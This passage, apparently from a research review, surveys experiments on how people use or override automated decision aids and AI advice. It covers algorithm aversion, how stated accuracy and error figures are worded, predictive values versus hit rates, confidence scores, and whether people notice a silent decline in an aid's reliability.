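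The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast student success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who had seen both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% had watched the model do better. Those who had watched the model do better still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

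In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model perform estimated that about 47% of its forecasts would come within five percentiles, whereas the bonuses imply a true figure of about 18%. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own results gave a more realistic estimate of 37% for the model, and 32% for themselves. Yet seeing the model perform led people to make worse choices, and across the studies most of those who had seen it bet on the human.

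Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless. People who expect this may treat an ordinary mistake as a sign that something is badly wrong.

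It isn't certain why feedback had the opposite effect on the speed-dating workers. They saw a single total next to their own lower one, and 16 right out of 20 looks better than a series of forecasts that mostly miss. They could also override one prediction and accept the next, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made people accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could make even slight changes to its forecasts. Overseers who can override individual recommendations may therefore be less likely to abandon a system after it makes a mistake.

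### Estimating reliability from experience

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarizes a later experiment in which stated and observed accuracy again both affected trust, and did so more than confidence scores. The experiment is apparently the one in Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022).

The face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Participants who read that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew nothing about its record, and their final judgments were no more accurate. After all 160 faces, the informed participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed at 67%.

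The two results conflict less than they seem to. The speed-dating workers who read 70% also behaved much like those who read no figure, and the effect appeared only at 90%. In the face experiment, people who weren't told the accuracy guessed only nine points below it, so the figure added little to what participants already assumed. It's also unclear how far those who read the figure took it in, since their average final estimate was still eight points below it.

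When no figure is shown, people guess how accurate the AI is, and sometimes they guess too high. In the lie-detection experiments in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people who had no information about the AI's accuracy overestimated the low- and medium-quality systems but were about right on average about the best one. The more accurate they expected the AI to be, the more often they switched to its answer. Showing an accurate figure could therefore increase overrides of a weak system and reduce overrides of a strong one.

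*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) also suggests that showing a lie-detection model's performance can make people less willing to follow its accusations. But participants saw the model's accuracy and confidence together, so the effect can't be attributed to the stated accuracy alone.

People often seem to underestimate reliable systems. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend more on automation as its reliability rises, but the increase is smaller than it should be. The gap between actual and appropriate use therefore grows as systems improve.

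An overseer may also need to notice when a system has become worse than its stated accuracy. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. During training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. The researchers' fitted curves imply the following chances that a typical participant had pressed it within 100 trials:

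| Drop in reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

A good record made people less likely to report a small drop in accuracy, but also much less likely to report one that hadn't happened. In signal detection terms, people with the better aid had a stricter criterion and better discrimination. Their task was easier in one respect, because a five-point drop from 90% means 50% more errors, while a five-point drop from 75% means only 20% more.

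Participants in both groups took time to notice a decline. After 40 trials, reliability had to fall by about 10 points for a typical participant to have a 50% chance of having reported it. These participants learned the aid's usual reliability by using it, so the experiment doesn't show whether displaying a figure of 90% would make people equally slow to report a decline.

Experts with a strong incentive to judge their AI correctly can also be slow to do so. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The AIs' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%, but the players knew them only by nicknames and had to learn from experience how good they were. An AI could answer a question without asking its human teammates, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an AI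 for the rest of a game, in effect overriding all its remaining answers.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it, and a single bad mistake was sometimes enough. One AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

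Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and those teams gained 79% of the points that a perfect muting strategy would have earned them. They muted later than the perfect strategy would have in 73% of cases, often after the AI had already lost them points. This comparison is harsh, because the perfect strategy used knowledge of questions that nobody had yet heard. In another 18% of cases, teams muted an AI too early, by almost ten questions on average, and lost more of its help than when they muted too late.

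### Higher stakes and harder overrides

The speed-dating experiments differ greatly from most real oversight. The workers had no special expertise, used the model for a single session and lost at most ten cents per mistake. Yin and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions, and ask how long people would take to notice that a stated accuracy no longer matched a system's performance in use.

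Their finding that bonuses made no difference may not hold when the consequences are serious. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 863 participants, higher stakes raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points among people who received AI advice and had almost no effect on people who didn't. The study doesn't show whether higher stakes would also change the effect of a stated success rate.

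In simple tasks, inexperience may matter less than it seems. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of cases and people from the US military academy at West Point in 44.4%. But the study didn't compare different success rates. Someone with years of experience in a task also has much better grounds for doubting a figure than someone who has just read the instructions.

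Workers could override the speed-dating model simply by keeping the answer they had already given. A real override may take longer because it can involve checking a document, calling a colleague or stopping a machine. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people relied more on a facial recognition system when they were in a hurry. Most people failed to correct the system's errors even when they had the most time. The system made only two errors at each level of time pressure, so the experiment could easily have missed a change in how many errors people accepted when they were hurried.

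The speed-dating workers also faced no blame for their choices. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, by contrast, an HR evaluator could see how much some of the workers had relied on the AI. If an evaluator sees the same "95% accurate" label, a worker who wrongly overrides the system may have a harder time defending that choice, but the speed-dating experiments can't measure that pressure.

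The speed-dating model gave only a "yes" or "no", whereas many people now get advice from an assistant that can explain itself and argue back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that such conversations could give people more evidence about an assistant's competence, or persuade them with rhetoric and appeals to authority. It adds that nobody yet knows how well people judge an assistant's reliability over repeated conversations.

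## Does it matter which figure is shown and how it is worded?

"80% correct" and "20% wrong" describe the same system, and an overseer who applied the threshold rule would override equally often after reading either. But people sometimes respond differently to equivalent descriptions like these, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, participants rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

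### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with AI advice. In their first experiment, 175 students played clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. For the first 60 samples, an AI recommendation appeared above the picture. It was wrong on ten of them, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

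Before they began, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. The table shows how often students misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What students read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
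| "20% … wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% … correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

In Vicente and Matute's study, the only clear difference between groups was in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students who had read no figure. The tests found no clear difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", or between "80% correct" and no figure. Vicente and Matute's conclusion, that people resist bad advice better when they read the error rate than when they read the success rate, is therefore stronger than their data support.

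These students also may not have kept much of the AI's bias. After the AI was turned off, the three groups' error rates no longer differed detectably. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, but a later one did, and its unaided participants misclassified 13% of samples with the same mix of cells, perhaps because dark cells stand out more. Compared with that rate, only the error rate of the students who had read no figure suggests that they might have picked up a bias. On samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the groups did not differ reliably in how often they answered in the direction of the AI's bias.

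Neither figure made students noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right. This is encouraging, but the task was easy, so a suspicious student could look again and usually get the answer right. If an AI is much better at the task than the person overseeing it, the same suspicion could lead to many mistaken overrides.

The ease of checking may also explain how a single number could help students pick out the bad advice. In signal detection theory, a success rate should change only the criterion, but people also decide how closely to look. A student who has read that a fifth of the recommendations are wrong may count the cells more carefully, and so tell good advice from bad more accurately.

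### Why earlier experiments disagree

Earlier results from two papers seem to conflict on whether wording matters. Vicente and Matute report that Lacson and colleagues, in *Effects of attribute and goal framing on automation reliance and compliance* (2005), found that people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether they had read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, found that people accepted an AI's suggestions more when they saw no performance figure. According to Vicente and Matute, "80% accuracy" and "20% error rate" both lowered acceptance in Kim and Song's work, with no detectable difference between the two wordings.

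The tasks were very different. Lacson and colleagues asked people to spot a signal letter among other letters, so participants could check the aid's answer by looking again, as they could with the tissue samples. Kim and Song used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people decide which items would matter most to someone stranded in a desert, and few people can check an answer to that. Reminding them that the AI makes mistakes gives them a reason to doubt it but doesn't help them find the mistakes, and "80% accuracy" may remind them as well as "20% error rate" does. This is only a guess, since nobody has compared the wordings across both kinds of task in one experiment.

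Differences in the stakes are a less convincing explanation. Vicente and Matute chose a medical setting partly because it seemed more serious, but Lacson and colleagues found a framing effect even in a task that used letters on a screen.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Vicente and Matute counted how often people followed wrong advice, whereas Kim and Song measured acceptance of the AI's suggestions in general, which can't show whether people rejected the ones they should have.

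The results differ less than they seem to, because students in the tissue experiment who read either figure made fewer errors on average than those who read none. Across the studies, the evidence that an 80% figure can make people warier is stronger than the evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

By contrast, people using Yin and colleagues' speed-dating model were not detectably warier when shown a stated accuracy of even 60% than when shown no figure. People's prior expectations probably matter here. Someone who expects a medical AI to be nearly perfect will be disappointed by 80%, while someone who expects a dating model to do little better than guessing may be impressed.

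### Warnings without a number

A warning may work without a number. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that diagnostic AI could help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and could be biased and wrong. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. In both experiments, the AI was wrong only on samples with 60% dark cells, and the table shows errors on those samples.

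| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in experiment 2. In experiment 3, the same warning made no detectable difference while the AI was on, and people who had both the warning and the AI made about eight times as many errors as people without the AI. Participants varied a lot within each group, so both results could be consistent with a modest benefit that experiment 2 overestimated and experiment 3 underestimated.

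The evidence that warnings about possible errors stop people from absorbing an AI's bias is more consistent, though still indirect. After the AI was turned off in experiment 3, only unwarned people did clearly worse than people who had never had its help, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly from each other. In all three experiments, warned people made fewer of the AI's mistakes afterwards than unwarned people, so the effect is probably real. It didn't extend to ambiguous samples. In experiment 3, even warned people classified evenly split samples in line with the AI's bias more often than people who had never used it.

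Stronger wording may help more. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to look for cancers in mammograms, some of which had red boxes marking suspicious areas. Participants who read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly did no better than those who read that the boxes were very helpful.

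In a second experiment with 40 people, half read that the boxes were often "INCORRECT" and should be ignored. This was fair, since only 60 of the 105 boxes marked a cancer. When a box was wrong, these participants missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than participants whose instructions praised the boxes and told them to use them. They found as many cancers when the box was right, but wrong boxes still misled them somewhat.

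It's hard to know how much of this came from the warning. It also told participants to ignore the boxes, while the comparison group was told to use them, so the advantage may partly reflect harm done by that encouragement. In a third experiment, only 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, which is closer to real screening but still far above the usual rate. There, the strong message reduced false alarms but not missed cancers, which are usually the more serious error.

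Warnings can also make people distrust a good system. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias.

### Which rate the figure measures

A figure can be true and clearly worded but still not be the one the overseer needs. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three kinds of figure for the same automated detector. Sixty students used a joystick to keep simulated drones level while they checked the drones' photographs for people, whom they were to report as threats. The detector sounded an alarm when it registered a person. Students could not see the steering display and the photographs at the same time, so each check of the photographs took time away from steering.

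Each student did 50 rounds with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one, and 15 rounds in each set contained a threat. With the weaker detector, 13 of the 24 alarms were right, and two of the 26 silences were wrong. One group of students saw the overall success rate. Another saw the two predictive values, which are the share of alarms that were right and the share of silences that were right. The third saw the detector's sensitivity (the share of threats that set off the alarm) and specificity (the share of safe rounds without an alarm), which Du and colleagues call the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate.

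| Figures shown | Weaker detector | Silences accepted without checking | Better detector | Silences accepted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Predictive values | alarms 54%, silences 92% | 84% | alarms 78%, silences 97% | 91% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

The threshold rule helps explain the results for the weaker detector. Suppose a check is worthwhile only if the chance that the detector has missed a threat is above 20%. When the detector is silent, the true chance is 2 in 26, or 8%, so the student should keep steering. A student who saw "74%" might think a silence had a 26% chance of being wrong, and would check. A student who mistook the 69% correct-rejection rate for the share of silences that were right would put the chance at 31%, and would also check.

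This doesn't explain everything. With the better detector, the overall success rate was 90% and the correct-rejection rate was 89%, yet students who saw the correct-rejection rate made about twice as many unnecessary checks. They may have found it hard to use a pair of rates calculated separately for cases with and without a threat, because they didn't know which kind of case they were facing.

Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates detected threats about as well as the others, but they earned the lowest total scores because they spent less time steering. Students who saw predictive values made fewer checks than those who saw the overall success rate, but the two groups' total scores were similar. The type of figure had no detectable effect on how often students reported a threat after an alarm without checking, or on how much they said they trusted the detector.

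Du and colleagues judge these choices against an ideal of accepting 92% of silences when 92% are right. This standard is questionable because the silences are all alike, so the student can't tell which 8% are wrong. If an 8% risk doesn't justify a check, the student should accept every silence. The students who saw predictive values still came closest to accepting every silence.

The same problem affects their example of an airport scanner, which also shows how much the base rate matters. The scanner sounds an alarm for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless ones, and 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags:

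| | Threat | Harmless | Share with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |

Du and colleagues say that the officer needs to search only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm, but the officer can't tell which 16. The officer should therefore search all of them if missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search, as it surely is at an airport. Also searching the bags that don't set off the alarm would make sense only if a miss were about 1,900 times as bad.

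The scanner's three usual figures (overall success rate, hit rate and correct-rejection rate) are all 95%. An officer who saw only "95%" might think that nearly every alarm was real, or that one in twenty bags that didn't set off the alarm contained a threat. Both beliefs are badly wrong, and the second would justify very many needless searches.

The drone detector's predictive values depend on the base rate, as the disease-screening system's do. The better detector's alarms were right 78% of the time when 30% of rounds contained a threat. If only 1% of rounds did, about 8% of its alarms would be right. A designer who copied the figure from a trial to a place with fewer threats would give overseers far too much confidence in each alarm. Hit and correct-rejection rates are less sensitive to the base rate, which is partly why test makers report them, but someone then has to combine them with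 the local base rate to work out how likely an alarm is to be right.

The students in this experiment had to estimate the base rate themselves. They might have made better use of hit and correct-rejection rates if they had known the base rate, or if they had seen counts such as "13 of 24 alarms were right" instead of percentages. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts, but they did not test counts.

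### Explaining the figure with an analogy

Another approach is to keep the ordinary success rate and explain it better. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, some also read that the system was 75% accurate, and others read both that figure and an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of the five-day weather forecast, French trains or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine.

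The stated accuracy did not detectably change how often people switched to the system's answer or how well they told its good advice from its bad. Final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it, and only 48% when people also read an analogy. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so the average participant in every group would have done better accepting all of its recommendations.

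The analogies seemed to make the figure clearer to some people. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well reported understanding the system better, and found the analogy more useful, than those who didn't. But overall, people who read analogies did not report better understanding. Many had no idea how punctual French trains were, and some distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system too. Others said the percentage was already clear enough.

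In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three analogies. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts and the vaccine than with French trains, but the choice of analogy made no detectable difference to how they used the advice. Everyone saw analogies, so the follow-up couldn't show whether people would have done better without them.

He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made the system's errors more vivid, which led people to prefer their own answers. This is possible, but the study did not detect that people who read analogies followed the system less often. Some of the accuracy gap may have come from the answers people gave before they saw the system's advice.

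### Is understanding the figure enough?

Understanding a figure does not seem to be enough to use it well. Du and colleagues explained the figures to their students unusually thoroughly. Each student learned what their figures meant and had to calculate them correctly from an example before starting. Students shown hit and correct-rejection rates still checked for threats far too often when the detector was silent. They knew how the detector behaved when there was a threat, but they needed to know how likely a threat was when the detector was silent.

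Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong may not stop people from following its bad advice. At the end of Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read no figure estimated on average that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. Students who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, perhaps because a few mistakenly gave the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate. The students with no figure made the best estimate but had followed bad advice most often. They may have worked out the error rate too late to use it, or noticed errors in general without recognising the particular ones that misled them.

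People also need to know how accurate they are themselves. In the loan study, He and colleagues think that participants overestimated their own skill, although they did not test this directly. In a pilot study, 20 people without the system got only 43% of the loans right, worse than tossing a coin. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time can understand "75% accurate" perfectly and still see good reason to override. Explaining the 75% better would not correct that belief, but showing people their own score might, as it seems to have done for the workers in Yin and colleagues' study.

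## Does showing confidence in each recommendation help people override the right ones?

Showing people a model's high overall success rate can make them accept more of its wrong predictions as well as its right ones, as happened in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested an alternative, confidence scores that differ from case to case. People tend to follow a system more when its score is higher, but in most experiments showing the scores has not made their decisions more accurate.

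### Following the score without deciding better

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 workers on Mechanical Turk to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, workers saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned that much. They gave an answer, received information from a model, and then chose between the model's answer and their own. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

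Half of the workers saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence predictions were more common than usual.

Workers who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Workers who saw the scores switched more often than the first group when the score was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. The pattern was the same among workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

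Yet the scores did not detectably improve final accuracy. On their own, workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the model were less accurate on the same cases. Their answers usually matched when the score was high, so workers had few answers to change. When it was low, the workers' own answers were no better than the model's.

This problem is hard to avoid in yes-or-no tasks. A model that picks the likelier of two answers always has at least 50% confidence in it, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a calibrated score can justify an override only when combined with the person's own evidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 55%, the person is right on 65% of such cases, and the two make errors independently. When they disagree, the model is right only about 40% of the time, so the person should override it. But if the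 person is right on just 50% of such cases, the model is right in 55% of the disagreements and the person should follow it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model. Half knowingly worked with a version that didn't use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. They didn't override it detectably more often than the others did, or benefit more from the scores. But the advantage was small, since the weaker model was right 83% of the time on test data and the full one 84%.

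The experiment was also small, with 36 workers on each side of the comparison, so it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

A system may display its overall accuracy and a confidence score together. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose 2022 experiment found that accuracy figures affected trust more than confidence scores did, gave 1,224 workers the speed-dating task with both on the screen. They varied three things, each at two levels, which made eight groups:

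- The confidence scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8, or all between 0.8 and 1.
- The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%.
- The observed accuracy, which workers learned after twenty dates, was 55% or 95%.

Workers also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right. The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The rows for the first twenty dates cover only the groups whose model predicted 55% of those dates correctly.

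| Stage | Comparison | Belief that predictions were right | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First twenty dates | High or low confidence scores | 0.72 | 0.15, could be chance |
| First twenty dates | Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| After feedback | High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | not detected |
| After feedback | Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| After feedback | Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

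In the groups whose model got 95% of the first twenty dates right, higher scores again raised belief before feedback (d = 0.47) but had no detectable effect on switching.

A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 percentage points in the groups in the first rows. Accuracy and confidence had effects of almost the same size at that stage (0.17 and 0.15), so this doesn't establish that accuracy mattered more. The clearest difference came after feedback, when observed accuracy had a large effect on switching and confidence had no detectable effect.

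It is strange that people would believe a prediction more but not follow it more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate. People may also switch only when their belief in a prediction passes a threshold, and in the groups in the first rows, higher scores raised that belief by only about seven percentage points. Or workers may have anchored on the score, since they stated their belief as a number between 0 and 1 shortly after reading a confidence score on the same scale. If so, the large effect on belief is weak evidence of how much the scores convinced them.

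This result conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' than it appears to, because each of Rechkemmer and Yin's workers saw only high scores or only low ones. The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a generally confident system more often, not whether they can use scores to pick out its doubtful recommendations. Someone who sees only scores above 0.8 may treat them as another overall average. After feedback, some workers also had good reason to ignore the scores, because their model had been right on only 55% of dates with scores of at least 0.8.

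### More suspicion, but no better discrimination

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested scores that changed from case to case and reported results separately for right and wrong advice. They had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The students compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and adjusted for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

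About half of the students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, five of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, as were 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
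| Students who saw no labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students who saw labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% |

When the Recommender was labeled only "somewhat confident", students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. In signal detection terms, their criterion for rejecting advice changed, but they didn't get better or worse at discriminating right advice from wrong. Both groups of students chose the right vehicle on about 84% or 85% of missions.

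Changing the criterion from case to case can still improve decisions, but it could not have improved them much in this task. According to signal detection theory, someone about as good as the students at telling right advice from wrong could at best make about 86 right choices in 100 without the labels and 88 with them. To reach 88, the students would have had to accept about 98% of the right advice labelled "highly confident", even though this meant rejecting only about 42% of the wrong advice with that label. They shifted their criterion in the right direction but not nearly far enough, and part of a two-point gain would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size.

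Showing how the Recommender had reached its advice did help students tell right advice from wrong. For half of the missions, every student saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. Its errors came from missing or miscalculating conditions, so a careful student could find them on the screen. Discrimination (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15 because students accepted more of the right advice, about 91% instead of 86%. They rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice.

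Explanations don't always help people spot errors. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine people a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's income prediction. These people switched to the model's prediction about as often as people who saw only the prediction, and were no better at choosing when to follow it. The chart often showed marital status as the main reason for predicting a high income, which looks equally sensible whether the prediction is safe or doubtful.

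### Finer scores and different formats

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested a finer measure of confidence than two labels and found that people performed about equally well with and without it. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with answers from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also estimated how strong the evidence was.

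The researchers compared people's performance with several strategies for combining two opinions. The best strategy weights the person's evidence and the aid's by their quality, and one of the crudest settles every disagreement by tossing a coin. People's discrimination was closest to that of the two least efficient strategies.

Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 86.5% of the time by tossing a coin whenever they disagree with the aid, 93% by always following it, and about 95.5% by weighting the evidence perfectly. A display of evidence strength makes this last strategy possible, but people also have to know how good their own evidence is and combine the two correctly.

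Changing the format of the automated aid's estimate did not help either. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, presented the estimate as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or in words, with and without a visual aid. Performance was similar in every format and far below the ideal.

### Does the AI's accuracy matter?

Confidence scores have affected people's accuracy in some experiments, though not always for the better. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to identify distorted pictures, a task similar to the one in their 2022 experiment. People chose one of 16 categories, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Some saw all 16 categories shaded by the AI's confidence, while others saw only its top choice. The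 AI was sometimes less accurate than people, sometimes about as accurate and sometimes more accurate.

| AI's accuracy compared with people's | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of changing one's answer | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| Similar | 41% higher | not detected |
| Higher | 30% lower | 14% higher |

With the most accurate AI, people who saw its confidence scores changed their answers less often and still did better than people who didn't. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think that people without the scores followed a generally good AI even when they were sure of their own answers and its confidence was low. The least accurate AI also had the least well calibrated scores, which may have misled people. Because accuracy and calibration varied together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

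The shading may also have helped by showing people the AI's second and third choices, which they wouldn't otherwise have seen. The effects are also somewhat uncertain, because each group had only 20 to 24 people. Each person judged 192 pictures, and the analysis adjusted for how distorted the pictures were but apparently not for differences between people.

If confidence scores help with some systems and hurt with others, their average effect could be close to zero. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not differ significantly from the rest on either comparison.

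Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to confidence displays, which goes further than their evidence allows. They compared results across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and those differences could have hidden a real effect. They also had to leave out experiments that didn't report accuracy for people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

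The analysis suggests that the result of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task. Together they did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AI systems that were right 73% of the time in two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. But overseers of very accurate systems will often be less accurate alone than the system is, as people were with the hotel reviews.

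### When people's own confidence follows the AI's

Confidence scores can also change how sure people are of themselves, which is likely to affect how often they override the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's confidence changes people's confidence in themselves. Their 270 participants predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI and then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%.

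In the second round, people's confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's (d = 0.42). Part of the change remained in the third round, when the AI was gone. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised people, decided jointly with them or decided while they watched. Among people the AI advised, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points in the first answer and by only 3.0 in the final decision.

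People's accuracy didn't change. They were right about 64% of the time without the AI, and most were already overconfident, though their confidence was below the AI's 80%. As their confidence rose towards 80%, these people became more overconfident. Someone who is right 64% of the time should usually follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, but if they also feel 80% sure, they have no reason to prefer its answer. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can therefore lead people to override the AI too often.

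Li and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among people with an AI adviser, those with the worst-calibrated confidence rejected more right advice and reached the right final answer less often. They also accepted less wrong advice, as one would expect of people who trust themselves too much. These correlations were fairly weak and don't prove that the AI's confidence caused the mistakes.

No group in this experiment saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so some of the change could have come from seeing the answers or from practice. The researchers point out that some very confident people became less confident while unconfident people became more confident, but some movement toward the middle is common when people are measured twice.

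People who received feedback on each answer showed a smaller change while working with the AI, and no detectable change once the AI was gone. This is another reason to show people their own record as well as the system's.

### When scores could help

In several of these experiments, people had little to gain from the scores. Zhang and colleagues' model never had a score below 50%, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" in the vehicle task was still right 60% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues note that pilots in a 2006 study did benefit from confidence information when low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, because they could do better just by rejecting it. A score can also fall well below 50% when there are many possible answers, as in the picture task. Even a calibrated score of 60% can justify an override if following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting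 right advice.

Scores should also help more when people have information that the AI lacks, especially in cases where its confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues' workers had almost the same information as the model. But extra information isn't enough if the scores are uninformative, as they were in Xu and colleagues' deception tasks.

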